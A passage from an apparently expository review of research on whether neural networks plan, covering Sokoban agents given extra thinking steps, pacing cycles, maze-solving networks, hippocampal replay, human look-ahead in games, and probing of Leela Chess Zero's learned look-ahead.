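Bush and colleagues do not explain the small gain for DRC(1,9). It was the weaker player, solving 84.9% of unseen ordinary levels compared with 94.2% for DRC(9,1), and it applies the same layer's weights repeatedly. It may settle quickly on a plan, but often one that doesn't work, so the F1 score would rise without the network solving many more levels. Alternatively, nine ticks of the same layer may already complete most of the useful computation this network can do on a board, so 45 more would add little.

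The ResNet is the clearest case of a network that contains a plan but does not perform better with extra computation. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers. Their probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and those for the agent's steps up to about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network computes the box routes before the agent's path. Adding the probes' vectors to its activations changed the routes of both the boxes and the agent, most successfully at the first block. The ResNet seems to refine a plan over its layers much as the DRC does over its ticks, but it has no memory, so it cannot build on that plan when it sees the board again.

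Having no memory may hurt performance. Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet had more than twice as many weights as their DRC(3,3), but after two billion steps it solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with the DRC's 76.6%. The networks differ in other ways, so the DRC's ability to carry a plan from one move to the next explains at most part of that gap.

### How a better plan wins more levels

Some pushes in Sokoban can't be undone, so a plan completed one move too late may be useless. Extra thinking time should therefore help most on levels where the agent would otherwise push a box before finishing its plan.

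The timing of the boxes supports this. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that their agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. Without the thinking steps, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early on these levels, and much earlier than on the average level. With them, it placed the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner.

We can learn little from the result for the fourth box, because the researchers had selected levels that the agent never finished without thinking time. The delay in placing the first three boxes is more informative. The agent could have solved these levels by playing faster, or by taking different routes while placing the boxes in the same order, but instead it gave up some quick rewards. On average, the agent takes more than six steps to place its first box even without thinking time, so it can often improve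 its plan while walking. This may be why forced thinking makes no difference to the outcome of most levels.

On one medium level, the agent without thinking time begins by pushing one box a single square to the right. When it then tries to bring a second box to its target, it blocks the third box's route and can no longer finish. After six thinking steps, it starts with the second box and leaves room for the others. On another level, thinking makes the agent backtrack needlessly, though it still solves the puzzle.

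Bush and colleagues observed the agent's plan changing on their corridor levels. In the examples they show with 14-square corridors, the agent plans at the third tick to push the near box onto the near target, which would block the corridor. Over the following steps, its planned path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reaches the entrance, the plan for the first push changes, and the agent moves the box out of the way instead. The agent solved all of these examples with five thinking steps and none without them.

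The researchers chose the examples, and there are only a few, but they fit closely with the known mechanism. The agent's first move changes when the distant part of the plan reaches the square where that move matters. The intervention described earlier, which wrote a piece of the plan into the network's memory, had a similar effect without the extra time. It is the best reason to think that the improved plan causes the improved play on these levels, because without it, the F1 score and success rate could both be rising for some other reason.

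### Do the plan and the gain develop together?

If the plan produces the gain from thinking time, a network that has not yet learned to represent a plan should benefit little from it. Bush and colleagues tested this by saving a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it failed by default but solved with five thinking steps. Copies with more accurate probes tended to gain more levels, with a strong correlation.

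On its own, this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Nearly everything about a network improves early in training, so many of its abilities will improve together whether or not one causes another. All the copies also come from one training run. The researchers counted newly solved levels without subtracting newly failed ones, so a copy whose play was merely unstable could appear to benefit from extra computation.

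For each copy, Bush and colleagues measured how much its plan improved between the first and fifteenth tick of thinking time. The copies whose plans improved more also tended to solve more extra levels. This links the gain in levels solved to what happens during the thinking steps, and not just to how good the network is in general. Both improvements could still reflect a shared trend, but an explanation that leaves out the plan would have to account for why they appear together.

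Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the gain for much longer. They compared eight thinking steps with none and found that most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew a little more until about 200 million, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

The gain on medium levels shrank because there were fewer failures left for extra thinking time to fix. Without that time, the agent failed 52% of medium levels at 100 million training steps but only 23% at two billion. The shrinking gain therefore does not mean that the network was losing its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also suspect that the agent had learned when to take time on its own, which would leave less for forced steps to add. On hard levels, where more failures remained, the gain lasted.

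Bush and colleagues' correlation therefore probably depends on the period they chose. Their probes were still somewhat more accurate at the end of training than at 50 million steps, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues' agent was by then on course for a smaller gain from extra computation on medium levels. The comparison is loose because the agents are different. But anyone who tested only a fully trained network, on levels it mostly solved, could easily underestimate how much it plans.

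### Longer solutions and harder searches

On the corridor levels, longer routes needed more thinking time, as plan extension predicts. To check this on standard puzzles, Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by how many thinking steps their agent needed to solve them, and used a search program to find the shortest solution to each. Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer solutions on average.

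This fits the prediction, though less cleanly than the corridor experiment. The length of a solution counts every step the agent takes, including walks between boxes, so a long solution may consist of several short routes. Longer solutions also give the agent more chances to make a mistake, and anything that improved its play in general would help it complete some of them. But the required thinking time also rises with length, which a general improvement would not obviously produce.

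The smaller DRC(1,1) also solves more levels when given thinking time, and its plan also becomes longer and more accurate. But the extra levels it solves do not have longer solutions as the number of thinking steps increases. Taufeeque and colleagues take this as a sign that its capacity to plan is limited, which agrees with their finding that its probe predicts distant box moves less well. A network with an internal plan can therefore benefit from extra computation without showing the relation to solution length that would help identify the plan.

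The other comparison was with A*, which Taufeeque and colleagues had also used to find the shortest solutions. A* repeatedly picks the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining, then examines the positions that could follow it. The researchers estimated the moves remaining by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, counting squares horizontally and vertically and ignoring walls. The search takes a long time when this estimate is inaccurate, for example when two boxes are nearest to the same target or when a box must first move away from its target.

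The number of positions A* examined was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the agent needed, which makes sense if the DRC extends routes. In a long corridor with no side branches, A* has few alternatives to examine, but the DRC would need many ticks to extend a route through it. In a small, crowded level, A* may examine thousands of positions even though every route is short.

A weak correlation is evidence that the DRC does not work like this version of A*, but it leaves open whether the network searches in some other way. Different levels would be hard for A* if it used a better estimate. The number of forced thinking steps is also a coarse measure of the computation the agent needs, because most of the agent's gain comes within six steps and it keeps computing after it starts to move.

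### Gains without search

Thinking steps might also help simply because the DRC's memory starts blank and needs time to settle. This would fit the levelling off of the gain after about six steps and the results for DRC(1,1), but not the corridor results.

Settling and planning may also be partly the same process here, because much of what settles in the memory is a set of routes. A more direct test would show the network a different board during the thinking steps and switch to the real one just before it moves. If thinking time helps only because the memory starts out blank, the wrong board should help about as much as the real one. If the network uses the time to plan, the wrong board should help much less, and a leftover plan might even hurt performance.

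Maze solvers pose a more serious challenge, because extra computation improves their performance far more. Bansal and colleagues trained a recurrent network on mazes of 9 by 9 squares. When they ran the same network for longer, it could solve mazes of 201 by 201. The network may have learned to search for a route, but this result alone does not establish that.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, found that the behaviour of a network from that earlier work could be described more simply, as close to dead-end filling. This method blocks off any square with only one way out, unless it is the start or the finish, and repeats until no such squares are left. With 3,000 iterations, the network solved every test maze, with 100 mazes of each size up to 99 by 99 squares. On 143,000 mazes of various kinds, its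 output agreed with that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time.

In a maze without loops, the squares left after dead-end filling form the only path. The method finds this path without proposing routes, predicting where they lead or comparing them. It needs more rounds when the dead ends are longer, and large mazes tend to have longer ones. So a network that works this way will improve with more computation, and need more of it on larger problems, without searching in the sense used here.

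Dead-end filling leaves loops in place, because every square on a loop has two ways out. When Knutson and colleagues added loops to the mazes, the network's accuracy fell rapidly and its answers often retained the loops. Running it for more than 30 iterations did not change its output. A shortest-route search would have solved these mazes, given enough time.

The match with dead-end filling is only approximate. In the original mazes, the starting square always had a single exit. When Knutson and colleagues allowed it to have several exits, accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have worked. Adding even a small share of looped mazes to the training data greatly improved results on looped mazes, but the researchers could not identify the method the retrained networks used.

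These results weaken the case that a network is searching if it needs more time on longer problems. Many procedures that pass information from square to square also need more time. A behavioural test could separate some of them by lengthening only the dead ends and keeping the correct route the same. This should slow down dead-end filling but not a route that grows from both ends. The DRC's thinking-step results agree with the mechanism researchers found by looking inside the network, but those results alone could not have established it.

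Language models can also benefit from extra computation that produces no readable reasoning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models on artificial problems such as finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. On the hard versions, the models succeeded only if they could produce a row of meaningless dots before answering. The dots let them do more computation in parallel, but the models learned to use them only with specially designed training. Checking combinations of numbers is a kind of search, but not a search over sequences of actions.

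Recurrent-depth language models are closer to the DRC, because they repeat a block of layers before producing each piece of text. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion weights and found that its scores on reasoning tests rose with more repetitions. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, examined the same model's internal states while it did arithmetic. They found little evidence that it worked through intermediate results in order as the block repeated, and only small gains from adding repetitions. The model's improvement is therefore better evidence that repeated processing helps than that the model searches among plans.

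## Do agents delay acting in order to think?

In the thinking-step experiments, researchers decided when the agent got extra time. Some agents also take extra time unprompted. This is potentially better evidence of planning, because every step reduces the agent's reward, so training should remove stalling unless it improves what the agent does next.

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) worked out when this kind of delay helps an agent. Their model adds "thought actions" to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. A thought action changes the agent's internal state but not the world. It brings no reward and postpones later rewards, which then count for less. An agent with a perfect policy never takes one, because it could make the same eventual move sooner. Thinking helps only if the agent's later choice will be enough better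 than its immediate one to make up for the delay.

In Sokoban we also have to subtract the step penalty. Suppose the agent expects a total future reward of V if it acts now, and V′ from the end of a pause of n steps. The pause pays if

γⁿV′ − c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) > V,

where c is the cost of a step and γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent with c = 0.1 and γ = 0.97. If V is 4, a two-step pause has to raise it to about 4.46, an improvement of roughly 11%. Even a short pause is fairly expensive, so regular stalling in a well-trained agent needs an explanation.

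Training doesn't produce perfect agents, though, and some useless habits survive it. One still has to check that the time does something.

### Pacing in Sokoban

The standard DRC agent has no idle action, but it sometimes walks in a loop and returns to the same square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues define a cycle as any series of steps that starts and ends in the same game state. They recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, after merging overlapping ones. On one level, the agent wanders back and forth several times before it starts to push. When it is given six thinking steps first, it goes straight to the first box.

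Most cycles begin in the first five steps of a level. We would expect this timing if the agent were planning, but it is weak evidence of planning because walking in a loop is also easy then. The agent is usually still walking towards its first box. Once it has pushed a box, it can return to a state from before the push only by bringing the box back too.

The agent tends to pace when its current plan is a poor guide to what it will eventually do. On hard levels, the probe for box directions had an F1 score of 51.1% when a cycle began, compared with 68.1% at the same time step in randomly chosen episodes, outside cycles. During cycles, the score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside them, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37. On medium levels, the score also rose faster in cycles, by 1.40 points per step compared with 0.84 outside them.

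The faster growth is limited evidence that the agent delays acting in order to think. Walking in a circle doesn't make the DRC compute faster. A poor plan also has more room to improve, and the researchers matched the two groups by time step, not plan quality. The low score at the start of cycles is better evidence, though difficult levels might make the agent both plan badly and wander.

Two interventions address this more directly. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps before its first move removed about 75% of the cycles in its first five steps. The second intervention made the agent take N thinking steps just as it was about to start a cycle of N steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for 30 steps or more. This is a substantial match, since the median solution in the training set is 30 steps long.

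The walking itself therefore seems to matter little, and the agent can usually stand still instead. But neither intervention shows what the agent uses the time for. A network whose memory only needed to settle would also pace less after six thinking steps. A third condition could help, in which the agent skips the cycle and immediately makes the move that would have followed it. If it solved just as many levels that way, the extra time would not have been helping it solve them.

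The smaller DRC(1,1) also paces early in levels, and extra thinking steps remove just over 60% of its cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that more of its cycles are accidental. Alternatively, it may still have more computation left to do, because each thinking step gives it one layer of computation, compared with nine for DRC(3,3). The ResNet has no memory, so it can't gain thinking time by pacing. If it always took its top-rated move, it would repeat any loop until time ran out.

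### Making it cheaper to wait

The most convincing test varied the penalty for waiting. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions of DRC(3,3) for 800 million steps with an added action that did nothing. The penalty for moving stayed at 0.1, while the penalty for idling was 0.1, 0.09, 0.07 or 0.05, with three training runs at each value. If the agent moves in cycles to gain time, it should stand still when idling has the smaller penalty, but if the cycles are just navigation mistakes, a smaller penalty for idling should not make them disappear.

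When idling was penalised less, the agents idled more. The total number of steps spent in cycles, including idle steps, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly, so idling had replaced much of the pacing. We would not expect this if cycles were errors. It is the best evidence that training preserves pacing because it gives the agents time to think.

Agents didn't take more time overall when the penalty for idling was reduced, probably in part because of the discount on later rewards. In the earlier example, where V is 4, a two-step pause that improves nothing lowers the expected return by about 0.43. Halving the penalty reduces this loss only to 0.33, because most of what remains comes from postponing later rewards.

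The share of medium levels solved fell from 70% to 60% in this experiment. The researchers describe performance as similar, but the ten-point drop is about twice the original agent's gain from forced thinking steps. The new agents may therefore differ from the original in more than how they delay acting. Penalising idling less than moving also gives an agent a reason to stand still when it has little chance of earning more reward. The researchers excluded cycles after the agent placed its last box, which should remove most of this idling but perhaps not all.

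### Loops that serve no clear purpose

Some cycles probably don't benefit the agent. About a quarter of the early ones still occur after six thinking steps, and during some cycles the plan improves no faster than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that a small fraction are accidental, but there is no reliable way to tell which.

The researchers built one level with two equally good routes to a box. The agent took three steps to the right, returned to where it had started, and went left. When the researchers steered it towards one route on the first step, it kept to that route. The original detour may simply have happened because the agent had not settled on either route, although it looks just like pacing.

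When a level is already lost, the agent often circles until the time limit. Hanna and Corrado's model helps explain this. They assume that some reward is always within reach, because otherwise an agent has no reason to prefer acting to thinking. In a lost level the agent has nothing left to gain, so circling is no worse than anything else it could do, and is little evidence that it is delaying in order to think. In rare levels, the agent tries to put two boxes on the same target, repeatedly removing one to make room for the other. This also repeats a state of the game, but the agent is touching boxes the whole time and getting no closer to a solution.

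Nobody knows how the network comes to pace. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle, but its F1 score was only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". They take this as a sign that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle. It may not need to, because it could be responding to an unfinished plan, which this probe did not test for. There may also be no separate decision to wait. Before the network settles on a route, the favoured direction on the agent's square could keep changing and send the agent back and forth. Pacing and wavering would then be the same process, which training keeps because it often happens to be useful.

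### An agent that chooses when to simulate

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) studied an agent whose planning mechanism is known because they built it. The agent navigates a four-by-four maze with a hidden reward, which it tries to reach as many times as it can in 20 seconds. Each time it finds the reward, it restarts from a random square. At any point it can either move or simulate a route of up to eight steps, called a rollout. The agent chooses the imagined moves with its own policy, and a learned model of the maze predicts where they lead. The imagined moves, and whether they reached the goal, become input to the agent's recurrent network.

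A real move takes 400 milliseconds and a rollout takes 120, so three rollouts take nearly as long as one move. The researchers did not tell the agent when to use rollouts. After training, rollouts made up about 30% of its choices, mostly early in a return trip and far from the goal. Smaller networks often used more of them, and networks of all sizes used fewer as training went on. We would expect this decline from Hanna and Corrado's argument, because an agent has less to gain from thinking as its immediate choices improve.

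When Jensen and colleagues forced the agent to perform more rollouts before setting off, it needed fewer moves to reach the goal, and the benefit continued up to at least 15 rollouts. The benefit was much smaller when the network ran for just as long but didn't receive the rollouts' results, so most of it came from the content of the simulations rather than the extra processing. The pacing experiments have no equivalent control.

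Jensen and colleagues found that the timing of the rollouts also mattered. When they shuffled the timing but kept the number of rollouts the same, the agent collected fewer rewards. This kind of shuffle can be misleading if some pauses are longer than others. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, found this with a network that learns how many rounds of processing to run before each action. Cutting its longest deliberations to a single round lowered its reward by 0.089 on average across nine tasks, while cutting the same number of randomly chosen ones lowered it by 0.043. But cutting the longest deliberations also removed more processing, and when the researchers matched the amount removed, the difference shrank from 0.046 to 0.012. The network did tend to think longer where it mattered, but the effect was much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

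Delay can also hurt an agent when its environment keeps changing while it plans. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, paired a tree-search planner with a small network that sets how long to search. In their versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the game continues during the search, and a fast policy chooses the moves until the search ends. Adjusting the search time to the situation worked better than any fixed search time. For such an agent, a short delay can be the right choice even when the decision is hard, because the situation may change before a longer search finishes.

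### Comparisons with people and rats

Jensen and colleagues gave the same maze task to 94 people. To estimate thinking time, the researchers subtracted the time each person needed just to see and respond, which they measured on mazes with the best route marked. Like the agent, people thought longer before the first move of a trip and when they were further from the goal.

The match for individual decisions is weaker. The researchers led the agent through each person's moves and recorded how likely it was to start a rollout at each point. This likelihood correlated with the person's thinking time at 0.186, while distance to the goal alone correlated at 0.272. Once the researchers controlled for distance, the agent's correlation fell to 0.070, which is above chance but accounts for only about half a percent of the variation. The agent's behaviour suggests why people's thinking times might vary,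 but it doesn't predict those times well.

The researchers also compared the rollouts with replay in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Some hippocampal cells fire when an animal is in a particular place. While a rat is standing still, these cells sometimes fire in a sequence that traces a route through the maze. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed 37 recording sessions from three rats and found that the replayed routes passed through walls less often than expected by chance, and through the goal more often. The rat's next move matched the replay's first step 62% of the time when the replay reached the goal, compared with 40% when it didn't. There was no significant difference on trips where the rat did not yet know where the reward would be.

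This could mean that replay guides the rat's choice, or that the rat has already chosen and the replay reflects it. To distinguish between these, the researchers looked at pauses with at least three replays in a row. Later replays were more likely to reach the goal, as expected if each replay improved the next. But a rat might also stop replaying once it has found a good route, which would leave more poor routes among the earlier replays. The researchers could correct for this in their agent but not in the animals. In people, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning was more beneficial. This is also consistent with using replay to plan, but it doesn't show that replay causes the choice.

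The rats' waiting times don't show whether they paused to plan. The times did not vary with distance to the goal, probably because the experiment made the rats wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway. A rat that could plan during that wait would have no reason to pause longer before a longer route.

### What can a delay prove on its own?

An agent can benefit from delaying an action without using the delay to plan. Hanna and Corrado trained a network to imitate an agent that walked between two corners of a small grid. Before setting off for a corner, that agent produced a symbol, "A" for one corner or "B" for the other, which had no effect on the grid. They then rewarded the network for visiting both corners in order. It learned to produce "A", walk to the first corner, produce "B" and walk to the second. Producing each symbol used up a step but still helped, because the symbol triggered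 a habit the network already had. This strategy doesn't require the network to work out a route in advance.

Researchers who study human reaction times have long faced a similar problem, and one response is to look at more than the average time. In *Distributional signatures of computation*, van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026) asked people to find a small face made of black and white pixels in an image of random ones. The images had between 400 and nearly 320,000 pixels. They compared people with three models: one that checked places at random, one that always checked the most likely place, and a simple neural network that examined one patch at a time and kept no record of where it had already looked. The average time rose roughly in proportion to the size of the image for people and all three models.

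The averages therefore could not distinguish the models, but the full distributions could. The researchers divided each time by the image size and compared the resulting distributions. The neural network's distribution was closest to the human one, which had many quick finds and a long tail of slow ones. The model that checked at random was furthest from it. Two measures of fit gave the same ranking. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues caution that different mechanisms can produce the same distribution and that one system may use several. Their models also differ in more than memory, so the ranking doesn't show which feature made the neural network fit best.

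The same idea could make pacing more informative. Two agents might both pace for four steps on average before a route of a certain length. One needs four steps to finish its plan, so it always takes four. The other walks a two-step loop and then has an even chance of stopping or going round again. It paces for two steps half of the time, four steps a quarter of the time, and eight or more steps an eighth of the time. If its chance of stopping were lower on longer routes, its average would rise with route length just as a planner's would, and only the spread of its pacing times would distinguish it from the planner.

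Real pauses would be less regular, partly because a walk that returns to its starting square always has an even number of steps. An agent that needs three steps to finish planning therefore has to take four, and accidental cycles would add more noise. Still, if the DRC paces until its route is complete, its pauses should cluster around a length that depends on how much of the route is missing. Taufeeque and colleagues have already measured the length of each cycle and can read the plan at its start, so they could check this without training another agent.

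## Does behaviour show how far ahead a network looks?

Behaviour shows only roughly how far ahead a network looks. Thinking steps and pauses can reveal planning only in a system that can use extra time, but any system that chooses moves has a look-ahead depth, which is the number of future moves that affect its present choice. Researchers can estimate this depth by grading problems by the number of moves a player must foresee, or by fitting models of limited depth to the player's choices. Both methods are fairly good at showing that one player looks further ahead than another, but they don't give a trustworthy number of moves, because a player who judges positions well can make the same choices without looking as far ahead.

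### Grading problems by depth

A simple search program gives one way to define the depth a problem requires. Let e(s′) be the program's estimate of how good position s′ is for the player who has just moved there. If the program looks one move ahead, it gives move a in position s the value

Q₁(s, a) = e(s′),

where s′ is the position after the move. If it looks d moves ahead, the value is

Q_d(s, a) = −max_b Q_{d−1}(s′, b),

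where b runs over the opponent's possible replies. The minus sign reflects that what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. The required depth is the smallest d from which the program prefers the correct move, and keeps preferring it as d grows.

The number of moves a program has to look ahead depends on e, its estimate of how good a position is. Suppose two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to get four in a row wins. One of them can make a row of three with both ends open. A program that recognises only completed rows has to look three moves ahead to see why this is strong. The player makes the row of three, the opponent blocks one end, and the player completes the row at the other. A program that has learned to value open rows of three finds the same move by looking one move ahead. A network that solves "three-move problems" may therefore have learned to recognise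 such patterns.

Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. The model found the right move in 56.0% of new puzzles, and in 46.3% of those involving a sacrifice, where the benefit appears only later. Copying the move from the most similar training position gave 18.6% and 16.4%, so the model is not just looking up answers. But these scores don't show whether it represents the moves that follow a sacrifice or recognises the kind of position in which a sacrifice works. In Connect Four, the model's move preserved a win 67.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for a rule that considers a single move, so a player with almost no look-ahead could achieve most of the model's score.

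The scoring method also matters. Many tests count a problem as solved only if every move is right, so a longer solution gives the player more chances to make a mistake. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, a solution of L moves succeeds with probability p^L. With p = 0.98, the success rate is about 82% for ten moves and 55% for thirty, although the player is equally good at every move. Researchers can therefore mistake falling success on longer problems for a limit on how far ahead the player looks.

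The same image generator shows how to allow for this. When it had to find the shortest path across a map one step at a time, it succeeded on 88.8% of ordinary test maps but only 47.0% of those with longer paths. Accumulated slips alone would explain this drop only if the longer paths were more than six times as long as the ordinary ones. Distance probably makes each choice harder too, though the longer paths may also have been less familiar. A simpler solution is to score only the first move, which requires the most foresight.

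### Fitting a model to a player's choices

The second method does not need graded problems. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used it to study people playing four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. The game is easy to learn but has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, so good players have plenty of scope to plan ahead.

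Their model estimates a position's value by counting features such as unfinished rows and giving each a weight. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, repeatedly extending the line that currently looks best for both sides and discarding branches that look poor. To imitate human error, it adds random noise to its estimates and sometimes leaves out a feature. The researchers fitted the weights, the size of the tree, the noise and how often features are left out to each person's moves. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the tree.

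In games between 40 people, the fitted model predicted 40.8% of the moves not used to fit it, far more than chance. It also predicted which squares people looked at and, less accurately, how long they took to move. These checks matter because a model could fit a person's moves without resembling the process that produced them.

To study expertise, the researchers had 30 people play over five sessions. Estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all, while the rate of oversights fell. The players gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points, fewer oversights for 46, and better weights for none. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, so the finding isn't limited to the laboratory.

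Van Opheusden and colleagues also gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move to test whether their measure responds to thinking time. They found greater depth with longer limits, as expected if the measure reflects how much a person computes. The players did not become stronger, however. According to the model, they overlooked more features at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper search. Their results alone would not have shown that the extra time had any effect.

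The absolute numbers are less reliable than these comparisons. The model's estimated depth for most people was 4 to 6 moves, more than players themselves tend to report. Its search stops at random, so it often continues after the choice has stopped changing. Adding a rule that stops the search once the choice is unlikely to change lowered the estimated depth. The right threshold for that rule can't be determined from people's choices, but the effect of expertise persisted across a range of thresholds, so it is much better established than the figure of 4 to 6.

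Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of much shallower search in beginners in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. They used 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants, and asked people how likely each side was to win before they had played. A model that looked one move ahead explained 81% of the variation in these judgements, while one that searched about five moves deep explained 65%. The deeper model also used a more detailed value function, but letting the simple model search deeper worsened its fit too. Judging an unfamiliar game is a different task from playing one for an hour, which may account for much of the difference. Still, beginners in van Opheusden and colleagues' learning experiment already had an estimated depth of about five, and taking either number literally would be risky.

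### What Leela represents about later moves

With a neural network, researchers can compare such estimates with what happens inside it. The best-studied example is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. To study learned look-ahead, researchers remove the search and use only the policy network, which gives a probability for each legal move in a position. It does this in one forward pass and keeps no memory, so it cannot use thinking steps. Even so, a bot that used only a policy network of this kind reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, far higher than most amateurs.

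The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads copy information between squares. It learned its moves by imitating the results of tree searches, so training rewarded it for reaching a search's conclusions without carrying one out.

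In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of later moves in the chess network Leela. They count each side's moves separately, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's again. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, what it represents about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move.

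The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that turned the right move into a bad one. They then patched in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the effect in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela assigns to the right move.

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's destination in the middle layers, and the first move's destination near the end.

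One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, seems to carry much of this information back. It often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the number that controls this transfer to zero, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. This lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had much less effect.

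Other heads link squares that a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook, could move between. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from its destination, which should hide what the rook would do there. Blocking the heads for the piece that made the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

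Finally, they trained a probe to identify the third move from the activations. The probe first predicts the move's destination by comparing each square's activations with those of the first move's destination, and then predicts where the piece starts. It identified the destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The trained network itself therefore computes most of what is needed to identify the third move.

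### What the choice of puzzles does to the conclusion

Jenner and colleagues used atypical chess positions. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move, and discarded any in which a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. Of the rest, they kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of these moves at least 50% and the smaller network gave the opponent's reply a fairly high probability. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

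These choices were sensible for finding a mechanism. If Leela gets a puzzle wrong, nobody knows which line to look for inside it, and if the reply is uncertain, there may be no single third move to predict. But they mean the 92% describes how well the probe works on selected puzzles, not the share of positions in which Leela looks ahead, which could be much lower.

The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the square that Leela has just moved to, usually to capture the piece. The internal effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern, where removing the twelfth head's connection from the third move to the first had less effect than removing its other connections. The head therefore explains well how Leela handles certain sacrifices, but it is doubtful that it explains how Leela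 plays chess in general.

Using a smaller network as a filter removes puzzles that a small collection of heuristics can solve, but Leela has about 280 times as many weights and could have learned many more heuristics. A sophisticated pattern detector might also depend on the square where the rook will give checkmate. The experiment with the piece heads makes pattern detection a less plausible explanation, because Leela's choice depended on what the piece could do after it arrived. That is close to what we mean by considering a move's consequences, but a network could do it without working through a general procedure step by step.

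Because the set includes only puzzles that Leela solves, it also cannot be used to test whether Leela's success rate falls as the required depth increases.

### Five and seven moves ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are Leela's own third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the choice of the first move in most groups of puzzles. Patching the seventh's had only a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concluded that the seventh move is near the limit of how far Leela looks ahead.

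Part of this decline may come from the puzzles. Few have seven-move solutions, so Cruz relaxed the selection rules to obtain about 2,200 of them. The small network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious. Leela had to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but the rules set no minimum for the fifth or seventh. It could have been anticipating a different line in some of these puzzles, which would be scored as a failure for a probe trained on the official solution. The seventh move is also often unnecessary for choosing the first, because a player may already see a decisive advantage by the fifth.

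Depth also depended strongly on the kind of position. Cruz grouped puzzles by where the moves land. A future move had the strongest effect when the opponent captured on the square Leela had just moved to and Leela's next move went elsewhere. The effect was weakest when Leela's next move landed on the same square as the opponent's reply, as in a recapture. The pattern was similar for the third and fifth moves but less clear for the seventh. The twelfth head mattered more in positions leading to checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other positions.

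The recurring pattern suggests that Leela reuses a mechanism at different distances rather than having learned separate rules for each. In some positions even the third move has little measurable effect, and in others there is a faint trace of the seventh, so "Leela looks seven moves ahead" is a poor summary. Cruz acknowledges that the results do not settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

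Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play at a time, so their results provide little evidence about search. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves similar probabilities and gave a fairly high probability to one continuation of each. Only 609 of more than four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other.

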